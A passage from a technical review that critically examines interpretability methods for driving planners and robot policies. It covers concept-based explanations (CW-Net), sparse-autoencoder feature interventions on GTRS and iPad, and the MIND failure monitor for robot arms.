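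The classifier performed much less well. On scenes not used in training, the preprint reports an average accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23%, a recall of 77% and an F1 score of 0.31. If a concept such as "close to cyclist" had that accuracy, precision and recall, and applied to 164 of 1,000 scenes, the classifier would find 126 of those scenes, miss 38, and wrongly apply the label to about 420 others. The label would be wrong about three out of four times it appeared.

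Accuracy is the least useful of these figures because, in the same example, a classifier that never applied the label would still be right about 836 scenes, or 84%. Some of the false alarms may be correct detections that the labels missed, like the unlabelled traffic lights that VATLD's users found, but such gaps would have to be very common for the true precision to be much higher than 23%. The Nature version's own validation results also contain classification errors, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

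### Three stops that a driver misread

The team then put CW-Net in a real car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel with a support engineer and a researcher on board. The dashboard showed a map with the detected objects, the planned path in green, and the concepts as percentages.

#### Parked cars beside a pick-up zone

The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. But the dashboard showed a high probability for the concept "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver took over, moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The concept's probability fell and the car drove off, so the driver now blamed the parked cars.

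Moving the robotaxi also changed its position relative to the zone and everything else around it. Moving the parked cars instead would have separated the two explanations better. Kenny and colleagues add that the concept correlated with the robotaxi's speed across their tests, and that a threshold fitted to all that data correctly predicted when the robotaxi would stop and start in this case.

#### A stopped vehicle that was not there

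Elsewhere the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. But shortly before each stop, the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone and repeated the test, the car stopped in the same place.

The driver's first belief was clearly wrong. The researchers concluded that the planner had matched the scene to training examples labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", examples that had taught it to stop. They also stretched the two runs' curves in time to line them up, then measured the distance between them. The distance was 1.12 for the concept and 1.6 for speed, against an average of more than 200 for random events. This is an easy comparison, because any two stops will look more alike than a stop and a stretch of ordinary driving. Comparing these runs with stops at other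 places would have been a harder test.

Removing the cone does little to identify what did cause the stop, since a kerb, a map feature or anything else that stayed in place would have produced the same result. The evidence for the phantom vehicle comes from the concept's timing and the way CW-Net chooses paths. Across all the tests, the car also tended to slow when this concept rose above 50%.

#### A cyclist the planner could not take into account

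In the last situation, the driver was told to switch on self-driving while approaching a cyclist, at whatever speed felt safe. That speed determined how fast the car approached. The car stopped every time, and the driver assumed it was responding to the cyclist, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. As the driver noticed this over repeated runs, they became more cautious, and in a second round of tests they started from a standstill closer to the cyclist.

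The researchers later found that the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit them. Rule-based safety systems had overruled the planner and stopped the car, so an onlooker would have thought the car was good at stopping for cyclists.

This is the most valuable of the three results, because a test that recorded only whether the car stopped would have passed the planner. It is also the hardest to interpret from the screen. A score below 1% can mean that the classifier missed a cyclist the planner was taking into account in some other way. With an average recall of 77%, the classifier misses about a quarter of the scenes it should label. Only an investigation of the planner's inputs settled the question here. The preprint is not quite consistent about the remedy. Its conclusion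 suggests that training may have included too few cyclists or used an ineffective penalty, but more examples would hardly help a planner whose inputs leave out cyclists.

The preprint links the driver's change of behaviour to the concept reading, but this is limited evidence for the display because the driver might have slowed down anyway. The same driver had already approached a cyclist many times, and nobody repeated the sequence without the concepts on the screen.

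### Do the explanations change what people believe?

A driver's beliefs about a system affect how soon they step in. The AAA Foundation's *The Impact of Drivers’ Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* reports an experiment with 78 licensed drivers. Those with a weak understanding of adaptive cruise control were slower to brake, steer or switch it off when they needed to, and came closer to danger. A modest amount of information about the system's abilities and limits produced large differences.

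Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations online for 120 participants to find out whether people other than the safety driver would change their minds. One group saw CW-Net's explanation for each event, and the control group saw a generic explanation so that both had about the same amount to read. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief.

The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 without it. This gap of 2.09 is very large, about 1.6 times the typical spread of ratings within a group (the standard deviations were 1.63 with the explanation and 0.89 without). Ratings varied more among people who saw the explanations, which suggests that some of them were not persuaded.

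The experiment measured persuasion. Only one group had read a specific alternative to the driver's theory, so its agreement with the theory would probably have dropped even if the alternative had been false. The researchers had also picked events in which the driver was wrong and CW-Net helped correct the mistake. A classifier with a precision of 23% must also produce cases in which a driver correctly blames a cone but the screen shows an irrelevant vehicle. Including some of those cases, or adding a third group who saw randomly chosen concepts, would show whether people can tell when to ignore the display.

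The Nature version adds better evidence because its further studies asked people to predict what the car would do. The Rundown describes one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts, and another that analysed answers from 99 people who passed attention checks. The larger study compared CW-Net's concepts with information about speed and steering. This is a much tougher comparison than a generic explanation, since people can predict a good deal from knowing that a car is already slowing. The researchers reported that the concepts improved predictions, including during surprising events.

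The recordings for that study were made on public roads with a person driving, so the concepts on the screen did not cause what the car did next. Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), could give the impression that CW-Net was steering through city traffic, because it says the team deployed CW-Net to collect data on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. The participants may have learned to predict this planner, or they may have used the concepts as a summary of the scene and predicted what any competent driver would do. Neither study measured whether drivers who see the concepts have fewer crashes.

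### How much does "causally faithful" cover?

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the reward layer receives only the concept scores. In MIT AeroAstro's article, Kenny says that this "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered the braking.

Of the three vehicle tests, only the one with the cone fits Tomov's description. In the cyclist test, the safety systems braked, so the concepts explained a path that the car never completed. In the parked-car test, the team used a variant of CW-Net that calculates the concepts alongside the decision. The concept scores in that variant do not determine the path, so "close to another vehicle" only correlated with the stop.

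The concepts also leave an earlier step of the planner unexplained. They affect which candidate path the car takes, but the trajectory generator produces the candidates. If every candidate brakes, the car will brake regardless of the concept scores. The researchers prepared a fourth situation for the online experiment but dropped it after finding that the generator, not the concept, had caused the braking. To tell whether a concept stopped the car, an engineer first needs to check that at least one candidate path kept going.

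Where CW-Net does control the choice, its main design offers a useful guarantee that the score on the screen comes from the same numbers that produced the reward. This differs from AlpaMayo-1.5, where the written reasons had no effect on the path. An engineer can check a recorded CW-Net decision by lowering one score, recalculating the rewards and seeing whether another path wins.

The design ensures that the scores determine the choice of path, but it cannot ensure that a score matches its name, such as that the "close to cyclist" score depends on cyclists. Srivastava, Yan and Weng describe the same problem in concept bottleneck models, which also make their final decision from predicted concepts. They note that concept scores can carry unintended information, and that models built on a set of random concepts can be about as accurate as the best ones. Evidently, scores can carry the information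 used in the final decision even when their names don't describe it.

CW-Net's equations give a specific reason to expect this. The reward layer chooses between paths through the same scene, so it can use only the differences between their scores. Some differences match the names, since one path may pass nearer to a cyclist than another. But if the original planner also favoured smooth paths, for example, the new reward layer could copy that preference only if scores with names like "close to cyclist" also carried information about smoothness. Training rewarded CW-Net for copying the planner as well as for matching the labels, which would push the classifier to include such information in the scores.

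The screen could also hide a concept's influence. In the preprint's equations, the reward layer uses the raw scores, but the driver sees them as percentages. With the usual conversion for a single concept, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is as large a change in the raw score as a rise from 50% to 91%. The reward layer could therefore respond strongly to a concept that looked like zero to the driver. A reading below 1%, as in the cyclist test, does not show that the score had no influence.

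Kenny and colleagues respond to the complaint that labels often don't match what is on the road. In their example, the explanation named a vehicle beyond the traffic cone. No vehicle was there, but they write that the explanation was still faithful because the planner stopped after wrongly detecting one. This reply is fair as far as it goes. An explanation of a mistaken decision should include the mistake, and a display that corrected the label would have been useless for finding the fault.

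The reply assumes that the score represents a stopped vehicle, but the data also fit another interpretation. Cars approaching a stopped vehicle usually brake, so the score may have become a general signal that a human would brake. That would explain its link with braking across all the tests, the false alarm at the cone and some of the low precision. The driver would still be right to expect a stop when the score rose, but an engineer might waste time looking for nonexistent vehicles in the planner's input.

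Engineers could easily test which reading is right by comparing the score in simulated scenes with and without a stopped vehicle, then doing the same for red lights and pedestrians. If each raises the score by about the same amount, the name is wrong. They could also train a copy of CW-Net on shuffled concept labels. If that copy imitated the planner just as well, the change of less than 1% in driving performance would not be evidence that the named concepts capture the information the planner needs.

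### A proof of concept, on one planner

The researchers chose only three situations, and not at random. In each, the car did something odd or the driver misunderstood it. These cases show that CW-Net can help correct a false belief, but not how often it would do so in a month of testing, or how often it would create one.

The choice of planner also helped. Tomov says the team used an earlier, experimental version with notable gaps that CW-Net could help to explain. This is a reasonable way to test a diagnostic tool. A better planner would brake for phantom vehicles less often, so a larger share of the surprising readings on the screen might come from the classifier's own errors.

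The researchers accept much of this. On their project page, as The Rundown reports it, they call CW-Net a proof of concept tested in limited scenarios and on one type of planner. In the preprint they make a broader claim, that the approach works with any network that has already been trained. CW-Net should transfer fairly easily to other planners that score a set of candidate paths, because engineers can replace the last layer in the same way. A network that outputs a single path has no such layer to replace, so it would need a different design.

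Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a commercial display must not distract them, according to the project page. Finding a percentage and thinking about it might take two seconds, in which a car at 25 mph travels 22 m. The safety driver learned what the cyclist reading meant over many runs, with a researcher in the car and a cyclist in a known place. For now, CW-Net looks more useful to test teams, who can study a recording between runs, than as a warning in traffic.

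Even a test team learns only part of the reason for a stop. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can identify the type of training scene that the current one resembles, but can't explain why the planner found them similar. They suggest combining it with their earlier method, PW-Net, which compared the scene with specific training examples. An engineer could then look at the examples of stopped vehicles that the empty road by the cone most resembled, and perhaps spot what the scenes had in common.

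Another limit is that someone has to write the list of concepts before training. If the car really stopped at the cone because of a dip in the road, and the list has no concept for dips, the dip can only show up as a higher score for some other concept. MIT AeroAstro mentions adding more concepts as future work. A longer list would help with causes that engineers can foresee, while methods that learn features without labels start from the activations and name the features afterwards.

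## Splitting a driving model's internal state into features and switching them off

Sparse autoencoders are one method for learning features without labels. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied this method to two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPad, and raised GTRS's benchmark score by switching off three features.

Like CW-Net, both models score candidate paths and choose the best one. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao et al., 2025) describes GTRS, which scores about 8,000 ready-made paths and another 100 generated for the scene. It has a separate output, called a head, for each part of the score, such as avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and obeying traffic lights. *iPad* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) describes a model that generates and refines 64 candidates and gives each a single overall score.

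### Three facts in two numbers

A layer with 256 numbers can represent more than 256 facts about a scene by representing each fact as a combination of numbers, called a direction, rather than as a single number. Researchers call this superposition. It makes single numbers hard to interpret, because the same number can rise for several unrelated facts.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. Its encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths, z. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives a copy of the activations, x̂ = Dz, where D is the table of directions. Training minimises the reconstruction loss:

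‖x − x̂‖², the squared differences between the activations and their copy, added together

A top-k rule keeps only the k largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero, so the autoencoder represents each example with only a few features.

Suppose a layer has two activations but represents three facts as directions: (1, 0) for "car ahead", (0, 1) for "red light" and (0.6, 0.8) for "left-turn marking". The encoder measures how well the activations match each direction by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the products. With k = 1, it keeps only the best match.

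| Activations | Car ahead | Red light | Left-turn marking | Copy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | **5** | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (3, 0.5) | **3** | 0.5 | 2.2 | (3, 0) | 0.25 |

The layer's first number is 3 in both rows, so it can't distinguish a car ahead from a left-turn marking, but the features can. However, a car ahead with strength 3 and a red light with strength 4 would together also produce (3, 4), and the autoencoder would wrongly output a left-turn marking. The method relies on most facts being absent from most scenes.

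### From activations to a named feature

Motzkus and Bernhard's procedure has six steps:

1. **Choose a layer.** They use the activations just before the scoring heads. The model produces a separate set for each candidate path, so a feature can be strong for one path and weak for another through the same scene.
2. **Train the autoencoder.** The driving model stays frozen. An extra training term revives features that have stopped responding to anything.
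3. **Name the features.** People look at the scenes in which each feature is strongest. Grouping features that respond to similar scenes makes this faster.
4. **Trace a feature back to the camera image.** The method starts with the chosen path's score and divides it among the units in the previous layer according to their contributions. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a score of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. At the autoencoder, the method keeps one feature's share, discards the others and continues back to the image, which gives a heat map for that feature.
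5. **Link the features to the scoring heads.** The researchers change each feature and measure how each head responds.
6. **Intervene.** They set a feature to zero in every scene, and the model scores the paths again using the altered activations.

The groups included intersections with lane markings, straight roads and following other road users. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type or colour.

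Many features are hard to name, and Motzkus and Bernhard don't think it feasible to name them all. The heat maps can also be misleading. A feature may represent lighting or weather, which has no particular place in the image, or the car's own speed, which isn't in the image at all. Some features highlight everything except the object they depend on. In GTRS, the way the convolutional layers pass signals back can also brighten the centre of the heat map, which may hide the feature's real pattern.

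*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes naming visual features automatically by giving a vision-language model a blank white image, turning up one feature and having the model describe the result. People then don't have to guess what a set of street scenes has in common. GTRS produces no text, so engineers would need to adapt the method.

### Activation and attribution

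A feature's activation is its strength, which indicates that something is present. Its attribution is an estimate of how much it raised or lowered a score. In one scene from the study, GTRS followed a car straight ahead on a road that also had yellow markings for a left turn. Feature 162, which responds to such markings, was highly active, but its attribution to the chosen path was negative, meaning that it was estimated to have lowered that path's score. An engineer who looked only at activations might have mistaken the markings for a reason to go straight.

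To link features to heads, Motzkus and Bernhard start with attribution patching, a quick estimate:

attribution = gradient of the head's output × (feature's value − feature's average value)

If a feature has a value of 5 and an average of 1, and each extra point lowers the lane score by 0.1, its attribution to that score is −0.4. A feature with a gradient of zero has an attribution of zero, however active it is.

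They then apply activation patching to the most promising features. This sets one feature at a time to its average, reruns the heads and measures the actual change in each score. The method is more accurate but needs a separate run for every feature.

The quick estimate can miss important features when a score is near its maximum. Suppose a head converts a raw value of 5 into a probability of 0.993, and one feature, whose average is zero, supplies all 5 points. The gradient there is only 0.0066, so the feature's attribution is about 0.03, but setting the feature to zero would lower the probability from 0.993 to 0.5. The estimate may therefore screen out features like this before the accurate test.

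This could easily happen with GTRS's traffic light head, because a scene without a traffic light gets the maximum score. For such heads, Motzkus and Bernhard recommend studying the scenes with the lowest scores. They also suggest training future heads to detect violations, so that a strong output corresponds to something visible in the scene.

### What the autoencoder does to the driving

Since the heads now receive a copy of the activations, any error in the copy can change the path. Motzkus and Bernhard measured this effect with EPDMS, the driving score for NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives. The score runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies checks, such as avoiding collisions and staying in the drivable area, by a weighted average of progress, comfort and other measures.

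| Type of autoencoder | Features | Active at once (k) | Variation reproduced | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GTRS) | | | | 0.524 |
| Top-k | 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| Top-k | 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| Top-k (chosen) | 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 99.6% | 0.524 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 87.3% | 0.151 |

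A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested sets of features, so the smallest set has to capture the most general features. An archetypal autoencoder builds each direction by averaging real examples. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the archetypal autoencoder did badly because it memorised particular drives, since NAVSIM contains many moments from the same drive.

With no features switched off, the chosen autoencoder lowered the driving score by 0.027, or about 5%, and one with 1,024 features raised it by 0.028. Copying errors alone can move the score by this much in either direction. A closer copy doesn't guarantee better driving, as the autoencoder with 128 features shows. When a model chooses among thousands of similar paths, a small error may change which one it picks.

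Motzkus and Bernhard chose the version with 256 features because it had no inactive ones and came closest to representing the car's speed, acceleration and route command with one feature each. GTRS receives all three directly as inputs, so the test is weak evidence that the autoencoder also separates things the model has to recognise in the images, such as cyclists.

They also tested whether the features identify the recording a scene came from, which would be a sign of memorisation. They publish this result only as part of a combined score:

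½ × accuracy on the route command + ½ × accuracy on speed and acceleration − 0.2 × (accuracy on the recording − chance)

The chosen autoencoder scored 0.91. Even if the first two terms were perfect, the recording could still be identified 45 percentage points more often than by chance. A feature that seems to represent "left turn at a junction" might then represent a single junction that appears many times in the data.

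The chosen autoencoder may also be too small to undo superposition. The researchers define a sparse autoencoder as having more features than the layer has numbers, but they recommend a layer with about 256 numbers and chose 256 features. If GTRS's layer is that size, the autoencoder has too few features to give every superposed fact its own.

### A rear camera with no influence

iPad receives images from the front, front-left, front-right and rear cameras. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear image, the features did not change. They also found no measurable gradient from the model's output to that camera. They conclude that the model didn't need the camera to do well on its training data, and that other models trained on NAVSIM may have the same problem.

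iPad's design suggests another explanation. Guo and colleagues write that the model projects points along each candidate path onto the camera images and gathers information only from the views in which those points appear. A path that leads forward will rarely appear in the rear view. In that case, more varied training data would do little to make the model use the camera, and engineers would have to change how it gathers information.

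The scoring also does little to train iPad to attend to traffic behind the car. iPad trains on a score that counts only at-fault collisions, and a car hit from behind is usually not at fault. On the road, though, a driver needs to know about a motorcycle approaching from behind before changing lanes.

The model in *Driving on Registers* (2026) also makes less use of its rear camera. It compresses each camera image into a few sets of numbers. For the front camera, these sets differ and respond to things such as the traffic light and the vehicle ahead. For the rear camera, all but one are nearly identical. The paper suggests that this helps by reducing noise. *NTR* (2026) found such duplication in a model that learned only from planning. It appeared in all four of the camera views compared, including the front one, and extra training reduced it. Duplicated information can still influence the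 path, so these results are weaker evidence of an unused camera than the missing gradient in iPad.

### A car ahead and the traffic light score

The researchers next examined the group of GTRS features that respond to a car ahead. These features affected every scoring head. Some of the effects make sense, since a car ahead limits progress and can cause a collision. When the researchers repeated the analysis with paths likely to hit the car, the features influenced the collision heads much more, which supports the label "car ahead".

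One of them, feature 58, also affected the traffic light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a learned correlation, because a car close ahead has often stopped at a junction or a red light. A car that relied on this shortcut might do worse when it is first in the queue at a red light, or when the driver in front runs the light.

Patching shows that the feature influences the score, but calling that influence a shortcut assumes the feature has been named correctly. The scenes that most activate feature 58 may contain both a car and a junction, so the feature might represent "queue at the lights", which a traffic light head could reasonably use. An engineer could check by erasing only the car from the image, then only the light, and measuring the feature each time. The study doesn't include this test.

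*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) argues that statistics from the training data cannot separate a misleading cue from the true cause if the cue always accompanies it. Its method therefore uses physics to judge which objects could matter to the car, then flags any others that the planner relies on. This check would probably not flag a car directly ahead, because that car is relevant to the path. The shortcut is visible only because GTRS has a separate score for traffic lights. iPad has a single overall score, so the same analysis could not reveal the shortcut there.

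Switching off feature 58 altogether would be a poor remedy, because the collision heads need its information about the car ahead. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that engineers could block a feature's influence on selected heads, but they don't report trying this with the traffic light head.

### Switching off three features

The researchers instead switched off features 177, 59 and 71 by setting them to zero in every scene. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two were also influential and closely correlated with it. The researchers then checked the resulting paths with the benchmark's own rules rather than GTRS's predicted scores.

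| Measure (higher is better) | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Progress | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The new overall score is also 13% higher than the original model's 0.524. The share of paths that left the drivable area fell from 25% to 12%, but the car made about 16% less progress. In the examples shown, the car took slower paths that stayed in its lane instead of risky, fast ones.

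The benchmark penalises lost progress only lightly. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) gives progress 5 of the 16 points in the weighted average, so a drop of 0.10 in progress lowers the score by at most about 0.03. A path that leaves the drivable area normally scores zero. In a single stage of the test, a plan that made no progress but passed every other check would score 11/16, or 0.69, more than the improved model's average.

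Switching off the features may therefore have helped mainly by making GTRS more cautious. Engineers might get the same result without an autoencoder by giving less weight to the predicted progress score. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report that comparison, or the effect of switching off three random features, which would show how unusual the gain is.

The researchers also do not name the three features. They call feature 177 potentially harmful because it lowered several scores, but a useful feature could also lower scores. For example, a feature that represents a pedestrian should lower the score of any path towards that pedestrian. The experiment is good evidence that these features influence GTRS's choices, but weaker evidence that the researchers found and understood a fault.

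Motzkus and Bernhard may also have intervened on an unusually weak copy of the model. In tests by Li and colleagues, who developed GTRS, its individual versions stayed on the drivable area in 89% to 98% of cases, compared with 75% for Motzkus and Bernhard's copy before the intervention and 88% after it. The published versions also made more progress. The difference could come from the choice of scenes, the version of GTRS or damage done by the autoencoder. A separate drivable-area figure for the model without an autoencoder would help to settle this, but Motzkus and Bernhard don't give one.

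It is also unclear whether another team would find the same features. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose (2026), who report that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Engineers could train several autoencoders from different random starting points and check whether each one has a feature like 177.

*CausalVAD* (2026) argues more generally against adding an unreliable explanation module to a driving model that has learned only correlations, and instead changes how the model learns. Retraining takes longer than setting three feature values to zero, but it isn't limited to faults that an autoencoder happens to isolate.

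### A test in which the car does not drive

NAVSIM starts from a recorded moment. In the first version, as *BLUE* (2026) explains, the model plans a path for the next 4 seconds, and a simulated car follows it with no further input from the model. Other road users move exactly as they did in the recording.

Cao and colleagues designed the second version, in which surrounding vehicles react according to simple rules. It also adds a second stage with artificial images from places near the end of the first path, to test whether the model can recover from a deviation. Across 83 planners, the results of this two-stage test explained 80% of the variation in scores from a full simulator, compared with 70% for the best single-stage test. The two-stage test still doesn't let the model correct its path as it drives.

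Motzkus and Bernhard use the second version's driving score but don't say which set of scenes they tested. Cao and colleagues discourage unofficial combinations of scenes and scoring rules because small differences in set-up can change the result. Motzkus and Bernhard's 0.59 is therefore best compared only with their own 0.50 and 0.524.

A stronger test would use a simulator such as HUGSIM, described in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026). HUGSIM updates the car and other road users after every step, and surrounding vehicles react to the car. Engineers could then see whether the altered GTRS finishes more routes safely or gets stuck behind parked cars.

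Even a better driving score would not prove that the model now relies on the right causes. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* cites a comparison of vision-language-action models in which the models' accuracy on questions about causes was uncorrelated with the accuracy of their planned paths.

### Features that respond to a red light but don't brake

Researchers used sparse autoencoders on motion prediction before applying them to end-to-end driving. *Words in Motion* (2024) used them to refine directions that engineers can turn up or down to change a predicted movement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test on their own planner. The planner generates and scores 50 paths from one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (left, straight or right). Their autoencoder has 384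 features, 24 of which are active at once.

Features that tended to be active together formed four groups: slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The route instruction could be recovered from the most active group in 98.3% of scenes, a result made less impressive by the fact that the planner had received the instruction as an input. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, the instruction and the car's recent motion accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image accounted for 14% by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

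They also edited camera images, for example by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or pedestrian, and recorded which features changed. They then turned up those features one at a time in unedited scenes. If a feature represents a reason to stop and the planner uses it, turning it up should increase braking. The direction of the effect matched the image edit in only 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the size of a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other.

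The feature with the most reliable effect on braking belonged to the group for fast straight driving, and turning it up made the car brake harder. Naming features only from the scenes that activate them can therefore be misleading. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found a similar gap in robot models between what the activations contain and what the model does. Information could be more than 99% readable from the activations even when the fault lay in a later part of the model that produces actions.

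Gagvani and colleagues also used their features to correct the planner's path scores. This reduced the average distance between the chosen path and the human driver's by 3.44%, or about 5 cm. Unlike Motzkus and Bernhard, they compared the result with simpler alternatives. The same correction using the original activations reduced the distance by 2.74%, and one using an encoder trained from scratch for the task reduced it by 2.86%. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding any correction, with the autoencoder's features contributing about 1 cm. This planner was also tested only on recorded drives, so it is not known whether the extra centimetre would affect real driving.

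## Predicting a robot arm's failures from its internal features

Early attempts to interpret a working agent's internal state relied on people searching its raw numbers by eye. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) displays the memory of an agent that moved through a 3D world based on the video game Doom. The agent had to collect four items in a fixed order but saw only what was in front of it, so it carried 128 numbers from each step to the next as a memory. *DRLViz* draws these numbers as a heat map with one row per number and one column per step, with negative values in blue and positive ones in orange. Timelines underneath show facts from the simulator, such as whether an item is in view, and an analyst can drag them over the memory to look for rows that change at the same time.

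Three experts each explored the tool for 35 minutes. One found a row that was blue until a green armour came into view and then turned orange, and thought it recorded that the green armour had been seen. Another recording suggested that the row responded to armour of either colour, so the expert revised this interpretation. The experts had no guidance on where to look, and Jaunet and colleagues treat the findings as hypotheses to test by other means.

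MIND, a November 2026 monitor for robot arms, automates that expert's procedure. It names a feature using one set of recordings, checks the name on another set, and then tracks the named features while the robot works.

### Names that have to hold on new recordings

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIND for vision-language-action models. These models hold a separate set of activations for each patch of the camera image, each word of the instruction and each part of the coming action. A sparse autoencoder splits each set into features. For OpenVLA, one of the models tested, the autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 40 to 50 are active at any one position.

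Before looking at any feature, the researchers wrote a list of concepts. State concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the next action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels every recorded frame with the concepts that are true in it. A feature can be named after a concept if the concept is true in at least 90% of the feature's firings (precision) and the feature fires in at least 5% of the concept's occurrences (recall).

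Suppose a feature fires 200 times, 190 of them just before the gripper closes, and the recordings contain 1,000 such moments. Its precision is 95% and its recall is 19%, so the procedure can name it "gripper closing next". If several concepts qualify, the procedure uses the one with the highest recall. It also tries four thresholds for what counts as firing, because features are often weakly active in many unrelated scenes.

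The researchers then fix the name and measure again on recordings they had set aside. A feature keeps its name only if it meets the same thresholds and its firings come from at least five attempts, with no more than half from any one. Depending on the group of tasks, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features in OpenVLA kept their names when the objects and robot started in new positions. None of the model's individual neurons passed this test, nor did any feature from an untrained copy.

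### A gripper about to close too early

Ahmed and colleagues explain the diagnosis with a toy example of six features. The robot is reaching down for a black bowl.

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | 0 |
| Arm going down next | 0.5 |

Someone watching the robot would see the gripper close short of the bowl, but could not tell whether the model had misjudged the bowl's position or started closing the gripper too soon. The "gripper closing next" feature is on while the "gripper near the bowl" feature is off, so MIND reports an early decision to close.

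That diagnosis relies on a feature being inactive, which is weaker evidence than a feature being active. Because the minimum recall is only 5%, a feature can keep its name even if it misses 19 out of 20 moments when the gripper is near the bowl. The information may also be elsewhere in the activations. On the physical robot, a simple classifier trained on all the activations could detect every concept on the list, including those for which no feature kept a name. MIND's written reports still treat an inactive feature as a sign that the model did not represent the concept.

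### Splitting the alarm score

For each named feature, MIND calculates five numbers at every step. The first is the feature's activity, 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The next three are running averages of that activity over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames. The fifth is the switching rate, or how often the feature has turned on or off over the last 16 frames. The alarm score s is a weighted sum of all these numbers (z₁, z₂ and so on) plus a constant.

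The researchers fit the weights to frames from successful attempts and to frames recorded after failed attempts had gone wrong. They set the threshold so that about 5% of the successful attempts used for fitting would trigger a false alarm. The score triggers an alarm only if it stays above the threshold for three frames in a row.

Because the score is a weighted sum, its distance from the score of an average successful frame, s̄, splits exactly into one term per number:

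s − s̄ = w₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + w₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + …

Here w is a weight and z̄ is a number's average over successful frames. With three invented contributions, the split might look like this:

| Feature and measure | Weight | Now | Usual value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next, 16-frame average | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Bowl grasped, 64-frame average | −3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Arm going down next, switching rate | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

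The contributions add up to 3.1. If an average successful frame scores −2.5, this one scores 0.6, and nearly half of the increase comes from the missing grasp.

The split accounts exactly for the score, but it doesn't explain why the robot failed. The weights reflect which patterns accompanied failure in the recordings, so a feature that reacts to a failure can contribute as much as one that helped cause it. The ranking is fairly stable, though. When the researchers refitted the monitor on resampled recordings, the concept that had contributed most to an alarm typically stayed in the top three in at least 90% of the refits.

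The largest contribution to a prediction may also be hard for a person to interpret. In one failed attempt to pick up the bowl, 32% of the evidence came from a group of features that are on in every ordinary frame but had turned off. Another 30% came from the decision to close the gripper, and 13% came from a forward movement.

### Forcing decision features on

If a feature's name still fits on new recordings, this shows that the feature accompanies a decision. To test whether it also influences the decision, Ahmed and colleagues held the feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the simulated robot ran.

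For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, forcing a single feature raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Forcing other features, or pushing the activations equally hard in a random direction, raised the share by no more than 8 percentage points. The effect was weaker for the other two concepts, both "move down", where the share rose from about 35% to 68% in one group of tasks and 54% in another. Forcing all the "move down" features together raised the share to 100%.

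In π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, forcing a feature moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Forcing the feature for +x movement cut the share of steps with that movement from 36% to 6%, while forcing random features gave 48%. The researchers argue that the name is still right, because internal directions found by classifiers trained on labelled movements had the same reversed effect. Their argument is reasonable if the feature only has to predict the movement, but an engineer who turned the feature down to prevent the movement could easily cause more of it.

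These tests covered decision features in simulation. The researchers did not force any features on the physical robot, and they did not force state features such as "bowl grasped", which provide much of the explanation in the toy example.

### Alarms in simulation

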